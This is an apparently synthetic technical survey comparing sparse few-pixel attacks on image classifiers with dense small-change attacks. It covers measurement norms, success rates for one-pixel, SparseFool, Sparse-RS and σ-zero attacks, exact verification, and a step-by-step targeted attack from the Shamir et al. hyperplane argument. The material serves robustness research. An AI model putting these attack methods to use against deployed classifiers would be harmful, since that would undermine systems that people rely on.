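# What few-pixel and few-feature attacks show about how classifiers fail, compared with small changes spread over the whole input

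## How sparse and dense changes to an input are measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier returns a wrong label, though a person can usually still see clearly what the picture shows. Much of the early work, including *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), concerned dense changes, which alter every value in the picture by an amount too small to see. An attacker can instead make a sparse change, which repaints a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. According to Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, a dense change looks like a slight blur and a sparse one like salt-and-pepper noise.

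Dense changes alter values a little across the whole input, while sparse changes alter a few values a lot. Classifiers fail under both, but the failures may have different causes. A dense change may succeed because many small sensitivities add up, whereas a sparse change succeeds because a few values have enough influence to outweigh all the others. Whether this contrast holds depends on how the two kinds of change are measured and compared.

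### Four measures on four pixels

A computer stores a grey picture as a list of brightness values, one per pixel. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With ordinary 8-bit storage, one step in brightness is then 1/255, so a change of 8/255, a common limit in this field, is eight steps, or about 0.031.

Take a picture of four pixels with the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. A dense attacker adds 0.1 to the first and third values and subtracts 0.1 from the other two. A sparse attacker raises only the second value, from 0.5 to 0.9. Four measures of size are in common use:

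| Measure | How to compute it | Dense change | Sparse change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the values that changed | 4 | 1 |
| L1 | add up the absolute changes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L2 | square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | take the largest single change | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The sparse change is smaller than the dense one when measured by L0, but four times as large when measured by L-infinity. A limit on L-infinity lets an attacker change every value by a small amount, while a limit on L0 lets the attacker change a few values by any amount. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, so *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) calls it a pseudo-norm.

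Attacks with an L1 limit tend to produce sparse changes, and many papers classify them as sparse attacks, yet the sparse and dense changes in the table have the same L1 size. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 limit, added a cap on the change to any single value, and reran three standard attacks on networks with no special training. Over 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median 97% of the original success. The median peak change fell by 80%, and a measure they call effective support (the square of the L1 size divided by the square of the L2 size) nearly tripled. In the four-pixel example, effective support is 4 for the dense change and 1 for the sparse one. Success under an L1 limit is therefore poor evidence that a few values decide the outcome, and L0 is the measure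 to use for that.

### Pixels and channel values

Each pixel in a colour image has three channel values, for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 channel values. Images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32, with 1,024 pixels and 3,072 channel values.

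Papers on sparse attacks count either changed pixels or changed channel values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels has changed, whereas Cinà, Villani and colleagues let their attack alter each channel value separately. An attacker with a budget of 50 pixels can alter up to 150 values, but they must all belong to the same 50 pixels. An attacker with a budget of 50 values can reach 50 different pixels, but only by changing a single channel in each. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, warn that the two budgets define different problems and are not directly comparable. Dividing the number of changed values by three does not make them comparable, because it gives only the smallest number of pixels that could have changed.

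### What an attack measures

Researchers can measure a classifier's robustness in two ways. In a fixed-budget evaluation, they choose a limit beforehand, such as 8/255 in L-infinity or 50 pixels in L0, and count the inputs on which an attack can cause an error within it. In a minimal-perturbation evaluation, they look for the smallest change to each input that alters the decision while keeping every value between 0 and 1, then report the median or the full distribution over the test set. The two are connected because robust accuracy at a given budget, meaning the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack, is the share of inputs whose minimal perturbation is larger than that budget.

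For large networks, attacks give only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, which nobody observes directly. If an attack finds a working change of twelve pixels, the minimum is twelve or fewer. If it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed, so reported robust accuracy is also at best an upper bound on the real figure.

The gap can be wide for sparse attacks, because the attacker must choose which values to change as well as how to change them, and the number of possible choices grows very quickly. Cinà, Villani and colleagues note that finding the minimum L0 change is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks that changed 50 pixels per ImageNet image. A gradient-based attack with full access to a VGG network raised its error to 87.0%, while their own random search, which used only the network's output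 scores, raised it to 98.2%. Anyone who relied on the gradient-based attack alone would have overestimated the network's robustness.

That comparison depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the trained parameters, and so can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input value increases. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the results, which may be scores for every class or, in the strictest version, just the final label. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker is aiming for (any wrong label, or one particular label), and what changes the attacker may make.

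Success rates also depend on whether they include images the classifier got wrong before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90. The attack success rate, counted over the 90 correct images, is 67%. Robust accuracy, counted over all 100, is 30%, and robust error is 70% because it includes the ten images that were wrong from the start. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, counting only the correctly classified images to compare the efficiency of black-box attacks and all images to assess robustness. Cinà, Villani and colleagues treat an input that the classifier already gets wrong as one that needs zero changes.

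Comparing networks at a single budget can also mislead, because their ranking can change with the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots robust accuracy against budget size and finds that the curves of different networks cross. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defended networks examined moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget changed. The paper also notes that the available benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse changes, so the field has no agreed L0 budget like those for dense changes.

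The customary limits on CIFAR-10, 8/255 for L-infinity and 12 for L1, allow different amounts of total change. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96, eight times the L1 limit. If a network has higher robust accuracy under one limit than under the other, the reason may only be that the attack was smaller.

### Training on attacked inputs

The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which attacks the classifier's inputs during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. They made the attacked versions with one step along the sign of the gradient, moving each pixel by 0.25. Adversarial training reduced the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence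 when it was wrong was still 81.4%.

Later practice replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that increase the classifier's error and pulls the input back inside the allowed set after each one. Croce and Hein's 2019 paper describes this as the de facto standard, most commonly with an L-infinity limit as the allowed set. The training objective covers only changes inside that set, so whether resistance to dense changes carries over to a few large ones has to be measured. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) say in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that theory does not predict what happens with attacks under other norms, though in their experiments training under one norm did help against others.

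### The exchange rate on a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough that sparse and dense attacks on it can both be calculated exactly. It multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and chooses a class by whether the score is above or below zero. (With more than two classes, "score" here means the correct class's score minus that of one rival.) If an attacker changes each value x_i by δ_i, the score changes by the sum of the products w_i δ_i.

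A dense attacker may move each value by at most ε. The best plan is to move every one of them by the full ε, upwards or downwards according to the sign of its weight, so that all the effects push the same way. The score then moves by

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|),

where d is the number of values. Goodfellow and colleagues used this sum to explain why imperceptible changes work at all: no single term is large, but in a big picture there are a great many terms.

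A sparse attacker may change only k values, each by up to 1, the full range from black to white. The attacker does best by changing the k values with the largest absolute weights |w_i|, which moves the score by at most the sum of those |w_i|.

Now let all the weights have the same size c. The dense attacker achieves ε × d × c and the sparse attacker k × c. The two are equal when

k = ε × d.

That gives about 4,722 changed values, or 3.1% of the total, for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 channel values and ε = 8/255. The share equals ε whatever the size of the image. Scionis and colleagues use the smaller 4/255 as their reference for ImageNet, which halves the count to about 2,361. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 corresponds to about 96 of 3,072 values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the earlier account of how dense attacks grow with image size by pointing out that weights in larger networks start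 out smaller. This doesn't affect the exchange rate, because the size of c cancels out.

The L1 size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to each input value. Changing all d values by ε gives an L1 size of ε × d, and changing k values by 1 gives an L1 size of k, so the two changes are the same size when k = ε × d. If every value has equal weight, only this total matters.

A value of 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, not by the 1 assumed here, so the sparse attacker may have to change more values. If a whole ImageNet picture were mid-grey, the attacker would need twice as many, about 9,445. If the picture's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker could pick those with the most room to move, and the count would again be ε × d after allowing for the same limits on the dense attacker. When the weights are unequal, the attacker may have to choose between a value with a large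 weight and one with more room. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) show that the best attack on a linear score under an L1 limit is to push the value with the largest weight as far as it will go, then the next, until the budget runs out. They calculate that with an L1 budget of 12, this attack changes more than 24 values on average in random images, compared with 12 if every value could move by 1.

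### Uneven weights

Equal weights are the worst case for the sparse attacker. The dense attacker changes every feature, so its effect depends only on the sum of the weights' sizes, whereas the sparse attacker can skip features with small weights. Demontis and colleagues measure the evenness of the weights, E, as their average size divided by the size of the largest. E is 1 when all the weights are equal in size and 1/d when only one of them differs from zero. No single change can move the score by more than the largest weight, so the sparse attacker needs at least ε × d × E changes to match the dense one. Demontis and colleagues also propose a defence that raises this minimum by evening out the weights, which is discussed later with the Android malware detectors.

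The table shows this calculation for 150,528 values and three patterns of weights, with full-range moves allowed. The right-hand column uses a dense change of one storage step.

| Pattern of weights | Changes that match ε = 8/255 | Changes that match ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal in size | about 4,722 | about 590 |
| Drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero | about 1,280 | about 131 |
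| 1% of the weights hold half the total, in equal parts | about 94 | about 12 |

Even ordinary random variation reduces the count to roughly a quarter of the equal-weight figure (27% in the middle column and 22% in the right-hand column), and moderate concentration reduces it by a factor of 50.

The 50 pixels changed by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues contain at most 150 channel values, about 0.1% of the picture. This is far fewer than the 4,722 values that the equal-weight rule predicts for a dense change of 8/255. If real classifiers fail after so few changes, then either they are far more sensitive to some values than to others, or their response to a large change is not linear, or both.

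But the comparison is fair only if ε is the size of the dense change at which that same classifier fails. The customary 8/255 may be much more than a dense attacker needs. Goodfellow and colleagues show a photograph that the network GoogLeNet mislabels after a dense change of about one storage step per value. The right-hand column applies to a classifier that fragile. In that case 150 changed values are no surprise, since bell-curve weights alone would bring the count down to 131. Without the matching dense figure, a low pixel count is weak evidence of how uneven a classifier's sensitivity is.

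The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a few dozen input values have nearly all the influence on a classifier's output, at least in standard networks. On ImageNet, with an L1 budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255 on the change to each value, an attacker has to alter at least 1,275 values to use the whole budget. The cap lowered one attack's success rate on a ResNet-50 network only from 89.0% to 85.0%. If influence were so concentrated, the rate should have fallen much more, unless the budget was so large that the attack could succeed even by changing less influential values.

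Nonlinearity is harder to account for. In a deep network, the weights in the formulas above are replaced by slopes, which change with the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear approximation predicted the damage from small perturbations well, but noted that higher-order terms could in principle dominate for changes of finite size. Switching a pixel from black to white is a large change, so its effect may be much larger or smaller than the slope at the original value suggests. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that in trained networks, an attacker with a larger ε can reach the same success rate with fewer dimensions, at an exchange rate that depends on the norm. The figure ε × d is a benchmark for such results and does not describe any actual network. Explaining why a network falls short of it would require knowing the slopes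 at the original image and how they change between that image and the altered one.

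## How many pixels must change, from MNIST to ImageNet

Attackers can make real networks misclassify images by changing far fewer pixels than the linear benchmark of ε × d, although the number researchers report depends at least as much on their attack as on the network. The simplest case is an attacker who accepts any wrong label and a network trained on clean images with no defence.

### The one-pixel attack and SparseFool

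The best-known result of this kind is the one-pixel attack, which Su and colleagues published in 2017. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, a search that keeps the best of many random candidates and varies them, to find a single pixel that changes the label when recolored. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) tested the attack on 100 images per network, rerunning it with more pixels until the label changed. On CIFAR-10, where images have 1,024 pixels, the median was 0.15% of the pixels (about one and a half) for a VGG-19 network and 0.2% (about two) for a ResNet-18. A single pixel must therefore have been enough for roughly half of the images tested on the VGG-19.

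The one-pixel attack is slow, taking 100 to 170 seconds per small image in that test. Modas and colleagues designed SparseFool to work on large photographs. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image and changes one value at a time in order of weight, as the best sparse attack on a linear classifier does. Because the boundary is only flat locally, SparseFool re-estimates it and repeats these steps. On CIFAR-10, it changed a median of about 11 pixels for the VGG-19 and 13 for the ResNet-18, several times as many as the one-pixel attack needed.

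On MNIST the order reversed, and SparseFool changed fewer pixels than the one-pixel attack. On LeNet, a small early convolutional network, SparseFool changed a median of 13 of the 784 pixels, while the one-pixel attack changed about 74. The one-pixel attack needed some forty times as many pixels on handwritten digits as on colour photographs of roughly the same size, whereas SparseFool needed about the same number on both, so the comparison between the two kinds of image depends on which attack is used.

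For ImageNet, Modas and colleagues report that the median share of pixels changed to fool a network ranged from 0.14% to 0.29% across four networks. For VGG-16 it was 0.18%, or about 90 pixels. Their attack made no pixel brighter than white or darker than black, a limit that matters much more for sparse changes than for dense ones. A simpler version ignored the limit and fooled VGG-16 on almost every picture by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, about 19. When the researchers clipped the values to the valid range, the success rate dropped to 13%, so a very low count from an attack that skips this step is weak evidence of how few pixels must change.

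As a control, they picked as many values at random in each colour channel as SparseFool typically changed, and set each to its minimum or maximum. This fooled the VGG-16 on 18.2% of images and the other three networks on 9.6% to 14.5%, compared with 100% for SparseFool. So a few dozen pixels with extreme colours can sometimes fool a network even when placed at random, but most of SparseFool's effect comes from choosing the right places and colours.

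A more recent measurement on MNIST gives a similar count. Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, trained a convolutional network to 99.2% test accuracy and attacked the first 100 training images. They ran three solvers on the same objective, and these changed about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average. The network and images were also the same, so the whole difference comes from the choice of solver.

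### Fifty pixels on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues tested a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, allowing at most 50 pixels (0.1%) of each image to change.

Their random search starts with 50 random pixels, each set to an extreme colour (every channel either 0 or 1). At each step it exchanges some of these pixels for others and keeps the exchange only if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class. It exchanges fewer pixels as the search goes on. The table gives robust error for this and six other attacks on the same two networks.

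| Attack, 50 pixels | What the attacker uses | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | output scores | 30.3% | 29.0% |
| JSMA-CE | true gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA-CE, estimated gradients | output scores | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| PGD0, estimated gradients | output scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| CornerSearch (100 images only) | output scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD0 | true gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
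| Sparse-RS (random search) | output scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |

The VGG-16's accuracy differs by 68 percentage points between attacks, whereas the two networks differ by 2.4 points under the strongest attack. Testing with ADMM alone would have put the VGG-16's accuracy under attack at about 70%, when it is really at most 1.8%.

Robust error includes pictures that the network already got wrong, but these hardly affect the top result. No attack can bring the error below its starting level, so the VGG-16's error on clean pictures is at most 30.3%, the robust error under ADMM. Even if the clean error were that high, the random search must have succeeded on at least 97% of the pictures the network originally got right. The same reasoning gives at least 94% for the ResNet-50. The pictures already misclassified matter much more for the weak attacks, where JSMA-CE's 42.6% could mean success on as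 few as 18% of the pictures the network originally got right.

Gradients are a less reliable guide here than in dense attacks. JSMA-CE changes the pixels with the largest gradient contribution, and it did better with a rough estimate of the gradient than with the true one, though PGD0 did much worse. Croce and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the shape of the allowed set. Under an L0 limit, unlike an L-infinity limit, a blend of two permitted changes may not itself be permitted. If one change repaints pixel A and another repaints pixel B, each fits a limit of one pixel, but their average alters both pixels and exceeds it. Methods that take small gradient steps and project the result back into the allowed set can therefore get stuck on a poor choice of pixels.

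By changing 150 pixels (0.3% of the picture), the random search fooled the VGG-16 on every image the network had classified correctly, with a median of 25 attempts. Adversarial changes of 150 pixels must be common, since an attacker who sees only the output scores can find one so quickly.

The count also depends on whether the budget covers pixels or channel values. When Croce and colleagues let the same search change 50 channel values instead of 50 pixels, robust error fell from 98.2% to 92.8% on the VGG-16 and from 95.8% to 88.8% on the ResNet-50.

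### Medians of five channel values

Cinà and colleagues measured the smallest change that their attack, σ-zero, could find for each image with full access to the network. Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of changed values, so σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation in which a change of size δ contributes δ²/(δ² + 0.001). A change of 0.5 contributes almost exactly 1, and a change of 0.01 contributes about 0.09. After every step, the attack resets changes below a threshold to zero, and it raises the threshold whenever the network already misclassifies the image.

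On CIFAR-10 they attacked the whole test set with a WideResNet-28-10, a standard convolutional network. On ImageNet they used 1,000 pictures and a ResNet-18. The median was five changed channel values in both cases, out of 3,072 and 150,528. Other attacks on the same two networks gave larger medians:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| EAD (minimises an L1-based size) | 126 | 460 |
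| VFGA | 11 | 14 |
| FMN | 7 | 12 |
| BB, started from a misclassified image | 7 | 7 |
| σ-zero, 100 steps | 9 | 10 |
| σ-zero, 1,000 steps | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows come from the same attack. Running it for ten times as many steps halved the median on ImageNet and nearly halved it on CIFAR-10, so the figure of five could still fall.

These medians are lower than they would be for correctly classified images alone, because images already misclassified count as changes of size zero. When Cinà and colleagues ran a weak attack called PDPGD for only 100 steps on CIFAR-10 networks, its success rate within 24 changed values was often identical to the network's error on clean images. For one network, both figures were 10.31%, which means that every success counted within that budget was an image the network had already misclassified.

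The effect is small for the CIFAR-10 network, which gets 5.2% of clean images wrong. The median of the correctly classified images therefore lies at about the 53rd percentile of the published distribution instead of the 50th. That might raise the count from five pixels to six, or it might not change it.

On ImageNet the shift is larger and harder to estimate. The paper lists a clean accuracy of 76.5% for the ResNet-18, but its accuracy figures do not all agree with its attack results. Two adversarially trained ImageNet networks have a median of zero changed values, so they must have misclassified at least half of the test pictures before any attack, yet the paper lists accuracies above 55% for both. The attack results give a safer limit on how many pictures the ResNet-18 misclassified from the start. The weakest attack on it succeeded on 34.7% of pictures within 24 changed values, and that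 figure includes every picture misclassified beforehand, so at most 34.7% were. The median for the correctly classified pictures therefore lies no higher than the 67th percentile of all pictures. Since σ-zero succeeded on 82.6% of pictures within 24 values, the corrected median is between 5 and 24. If the counts are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between those points, it would be around ten.

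The correction can change a comparison between networks. One adversarially trained network in the same study has a median of three pixels on ImageNet, which makes it look weaker than the undefended ResNet-18. But it also misclassified many more pictures before the attack, and that alone may explain its lower median.

The median gives little information about the most resistant images. On CIFAR-10, σ-zero succeeded by changing at most 24 values on 99.2% of images and at most 50 on all of them. On ImageNet, it needed more than 24 values for about one image in six and more than 50 for about one in 25. Changing at most 150 values, 0.1% of the image, was enough for all 1,000 ImageNet images.

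### How far the true minimum could lie below

The number of pixels an attack changes is only an upper bound on the number that must change, and checking every possibility is infeasible at ImageNet scale. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to pick five pixels from an MNIST image and about 2.6 × 10²¹ from an ImageNet image, not counting the choice of colours. CornerSearch, one of the attacks in the table of 50-pixel results, makes about 400,000 queries per ImageNet image in its first phase alone.

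Kanzow and Weiß point out that sparse optimisation is NP-hard even with a quadratic objective, which is far simpler than a neural network. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an exact answer may still be feasible to compute for a particular small network.

Attacks on ImageNet show how easily a good bound on robustness can be improved. The random search of Croce and colleagues beat all the attacks they compared it with, including those with full access to the network. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on their ResNet-18 with a budget of 100 channel values and 2,000 queries, it failed on 10.7% of pictures, while σ-zero failed on 0.3%. With 10,000 queries, the random search still failed on 5.8%, while σ-zero, with 5,000 steps, failed on none. The random search used less information, so the comparison is not entirely fair to it as an attack, but it did overestimate the network's robustness.

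On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the strong attacks agree much better. With at most 24 channel values changed, the random search succeeded on 99.7% of images, σ-zero on 99.2%, and a version of a third attack, Sparse-PGD, on 99.8%. Agreement between such different methods makes a large remaining gap less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### What exact verification can establish

A verifier gives a lower bound on the minimum by proving that no change of up to k pixels can alter the label. The latest example is *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026). Its program first computes a linear function that, for any permitted image, never exceeds the network's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of a rival. The program can then calculate the worst k-pixel change to this function exactly, as with a linear classifier. If the function stays above zero even after that change,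 the label cannot change.

For larger k, this bound is usually too loose for the whole image. The program then splits the problem into cases, such as "at least two of the changed pixels lie in this group", and computes a tighter bound for each. It splits any case it can't settle into smaller ones. When a case contains only one set of k pixels, an exact solver decides it. Given enough time, the program produces either a proof of robustness or a working adversarial example.

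Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks, most of them on 100 images each. Five of the networks had been adversarially trained against sparse changes. They first searched for adversarial examples, using σ-zero on the grey-scale images, and set aside every image for which they knew of one within the budget. They then ran the verifier on each remaining image for up to 30 minutes (an hour for the largest network), using a server with four H100 processors.

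| Pixels allowed | Cases left after the attack | Proved safe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

Nearly all of these cases come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey clothing pictures of the same size. One of the convolutional MNIST networks, with 3,604 neurons, classified 94 of the 100 images correctly. For 32 of those 94, the researchers knew of an adversarial example with at most six changed pixels. The verifier proved that no such example exists for another 55, and the remaining seven were undecided. The median image on this network therefore needs at least seven changed pixels, however strong the attack. Attacks on other MNIST networks typically needed 11 to 13, less than twice this proven minimum, although the comparison is between different networks.

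The same results also test how often σ-zero misses a successful change. On the grey-scale images, it found no successful change within three or four pixels in 1,798 cases, and the verifier proved that none existed in 1,787 of them, so σ-zero missed one in at most 11 cases. This is better evidence for σ-zero than any comparison with other attacks, because it checks the attack's failures against proofs, but it covers only tiny images and networks.

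The CIFAR-10 test of the verifier covered one network with 4,852 neurons and ten images, with a budget of three pixels. The network classified nine of the images correctly. Of those nine, four had known adversarial examples, the verifier proved four safe, and one remained undecided. The largest network in the study had 34,688 neurons and classified MNIST digits. With the same three-pixel budget, each proof took 13 minutes on average. Deng and colleagues describe exact L0 verification as inherently combinatorial and restrict it to small networks for practical reasons. The ImageNet counts have no such proven lower bounds, so the evidence doesn't rule out a true minimum of one or two values for many pictures.

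### Whether the count grows with the image

An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. If an attack had to change a fixed share of the input, it would need to change 49 times as many pixels on ImageNet. The table lists typical counts for ordinary networks, with pixels and channel values counted separately. The counts are medians except in the second row.

| Dataset | Input size | Network | Attack | Changed | Share of input |
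|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 pixels | LeNet | SparseFool | 13 | 1.66% |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | Convolutional, Kanzow and Weiß | Best of three solvers | 11 (mean) | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | VGG-19 | SparseFool | 11 | 1.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | ResNet-18 | SparseFool | 13 | 1.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | ResNet-18 | One-pixel attack | 2 | 0.2% |
| ImageNet | 50,176 pixels | VGG-16 | SparseFool | about 90 | 0.18% |
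| ImageNet | 50,176 pixels | ResNet-101 | SparseFool | about 115 | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 values | WideResNet-28-10 | σ-zero | 5 | 0.16% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 values | ResNet-18 | σ-zero | 5 (corrected: 5 to 24) | 0.003% to 0.016% |

The share of the input that must change falls sharply from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet whichever attack is used, but how the count changes is less consistent. With SparseFool, the count rises about eightfold between the two VGG networks and ninefold between the two ResNets, close to the sevenfold increase that a square-root law would give. With σ-zero, it does not rise in the published figures, and it rises at most 4.8-fold after correcting for misclassified pictures.

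SparseFool's growth is unreliable evidence, because the attack is far from optimal on large pictures. With a budget of 50 channel values on the VGG-16, Croce and colleagues measured a robust error of 43.6% for SparseFool and 92.8% for their random search. Any attack's count is the true minimum plus its unnecessary changes, which may well increase with the size of the image. The better attacks in the study by Cinà and colleagues show little growth, from 7 to 12 values for FMN, from 11 to 14 for VFGA and none for BB. On this evidence the count grows much more slowly than the number of pixels, and it may hardly grow at all.

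That still doesn't isolate the effect of image size. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000, many of them similar to one another. An attacker who accepts any wrong label will tend to reach a similar class, as in the examples that Modas and colleagues show, where a Chihuahua becomes a French bulldog and an ostrich becomes a crane. Networks are also less accurate on ImageNet, so more pictures are probably close to a decision boundary. Both differences would lower the number of pixels that must change on ImageNet and could hide an increase due to image size. A clean test would be to train one architecture on the same pictures and classes at several resolutions.

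The low ImageNet count also bears on how uneven a network's sensitivity is. In the linear model with bell-curve weights, about 131 changes matched a dense change of one storage step. In that model, 24 changes, the upper end of the range for the corrected median, would match a dense change of about a fifth of a step, and five changes would match about a twentieth. If the ResNet-18 typically withstands larger dense changes than these, the low count must come from weights more uneven than a bell curve or from nonlinearity. Cinà and colleagues' results don't settle this, because the only dense-attack result they list for this network is a robust accuracy of 0% under a standard attack that allows much larger changes.

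### Convolutional networks and transformers

All the ordinary networks in these measurements are convolutional. They combine each pixel with its immediate neighbours first and bring distant parts of the image together only in later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and lets every tile exchange information with every other from the first layers. It's not obvious which design should be more sensitive to scattered pixels. A transformer could immediately spread the effect of one extreme value across the whole image, or it could dilute that value among the others in the same tile.

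Cinà and colleagues include one transformer, an XCiT-S12 for ImageNet, adversarially trained against dense changes. Its median was 23 channel values, the highest of their six ImageNet networks. The next highest median was 13, for a network they also class as robust to dense changes. With the correction for misclassified pictures, the transformer's median lies between 23 and roughly 50, and the other network's between 13 and 24. The transformer therefore seems to need more changes, but the two networks also differ in training and in accuracy on clean pictures, so the architecture may not be the reason. The result also doesn't show how many pixels an ordinary transformer can withstand. Finding out would require running the same attack on a transformer and a convolutional network with the same training data, similar clean accuracy and no defence.

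## Eleven pixels on MNIST: an explanation from the number of classes

None of these measurements explains why so few pixels are enough. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued that if a network has m classes, an attacker should be able to move any input into any chosen class by changing about m of its values. For MNIST, which has ten classes, that means about ten of the 784 pixels. The claim concerns targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. These are harder than the untargeted attacks behind the counts above.

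### Cells cut out by flat boundaries

The argument starts with a classifier simpler than a network, built from hyperplanes. A hyperplane is a flat boundary that cuts the input space in two, as a line cuts a sheet of paper. Each hyperplane has a linear expression, like the score of a linear classifier, that is positive on one side and negative on the other. With m hyperplanes, every input has a pattern of m signs, and all inputs with the same pattern form a cell. The classifier gives each cell a label. Twenty hyperplanes can produce 2²⁰ cells, a little over a million.

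Suppose there are three hyperplanes and the attacker wants to reach the cell where their expressions have the signs (−, +, +). Raising one input value by one unit changes each expression by a fixed amount, and these three amounts form a column of the weight matrix. Suppose one input value has the column (−1, 3, −2) and another has (−1, −1, 4). Neither column has the right signs, but their sum, (−2, 2, 2), does. If the attacker keeps raising both values together, the first expression keeps falling and the other two keep rising, so the input eventually reaches the target cell wherever it started. In general, by Theorem 1 of the paper, changing k input values is enough if some combination of k columns has the sign pattern of the target cell.

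The theorem does not limit how far the values must move. If the three expressions start at 50, −30 and −10, both values have to rise by more than 25, but a pixel can rise by at most 1.

Whether a suitable combination exists depends on the weights. Shamir and colleagues assume that each weight is random and as likely to be positive as negative. Each column then has one of 2^m equally likely sign patterns, so a single change is likely to be enough once the input has more than 2^m values, which is about a million for 20 hyperplanes. (An attacker can lower a value as well as raise it, so half a million would already give better than even odds.)

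Allowing two changes reduces this number enormously. Shamir and colleagues prove that the combinations of two columns pass through exactly 2m sign patterns, or 40 for 20 hyperplanes. An input with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns. If no two pairs covered the same patterns, they would cover all 2^m of them once n reached about

√(2^m / m),

which is 229 for 20 hyperplanes. The paper rounds this up to 250.

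This last step is not a proof, because pairs that share a column also share some patterns, so Shamir and colleagues checked it on random matrices. With 20 hyperplanes and 250 input values, the pairs covered about 35% of the patterns, half of the 70% expected from independent pairs. Coverage rose rapidly towards 100% for larger inputs. According to the paper's introduction, two changes typically become enough at about 250 input values, but at that size the condition in Theorem 1 holds for only about a third of the cells. More cells may be reachable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

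Theorem 1 therefore holds for any set of hyperplanes, and the result for one change holds for random signs. The figure of 250 for two changes rests on experiment, as does the paper's general formula, in which k changes suffice once n exceeds 2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k), because both treat the combinations as independent. Trained weights are not random, and exceptions are easy to construct. If one cell contains the inputs whose values are all below 1 and another contains those whose values are all above 2, an attacker has to change every value to get from the first to the second. Shamir and colleagues give this example and point out that it needs 2n hyperplanes, far more than the moderate numbers they have in mind.

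### From cells to a network

The networks in the argument use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's scores are a linear function of its inputs. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with many pieces that meet where units switch. This is true at any depth or width, including with convolutional and max-pooling layers.

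The attack on such a network works as follows:

1. Take the input x and any input y from the target class. Move in a straight line from x to y and record the network's m scores along the way. They trace a path of straight segments from the scores of x to the scores of y.
2. Return to x, choose any m of its values and freeze the rest. The network is now a function from m numbers to m numbers. Near x this function is linear, so an m × m matrix describes how the scores respond to the chosen values.
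3. Invert the matrix to find the change in the m values that moves the scores along the recorded path. Follow this direction until a unit switches or the path bends, then calculate the new matrix and continue.
4. Stop when the scores equal those of y. The altered input now gets the label of y, although it differs from x in at most m values.

The number m appears because the attacker has m scores to match and so needs m adjustable values.

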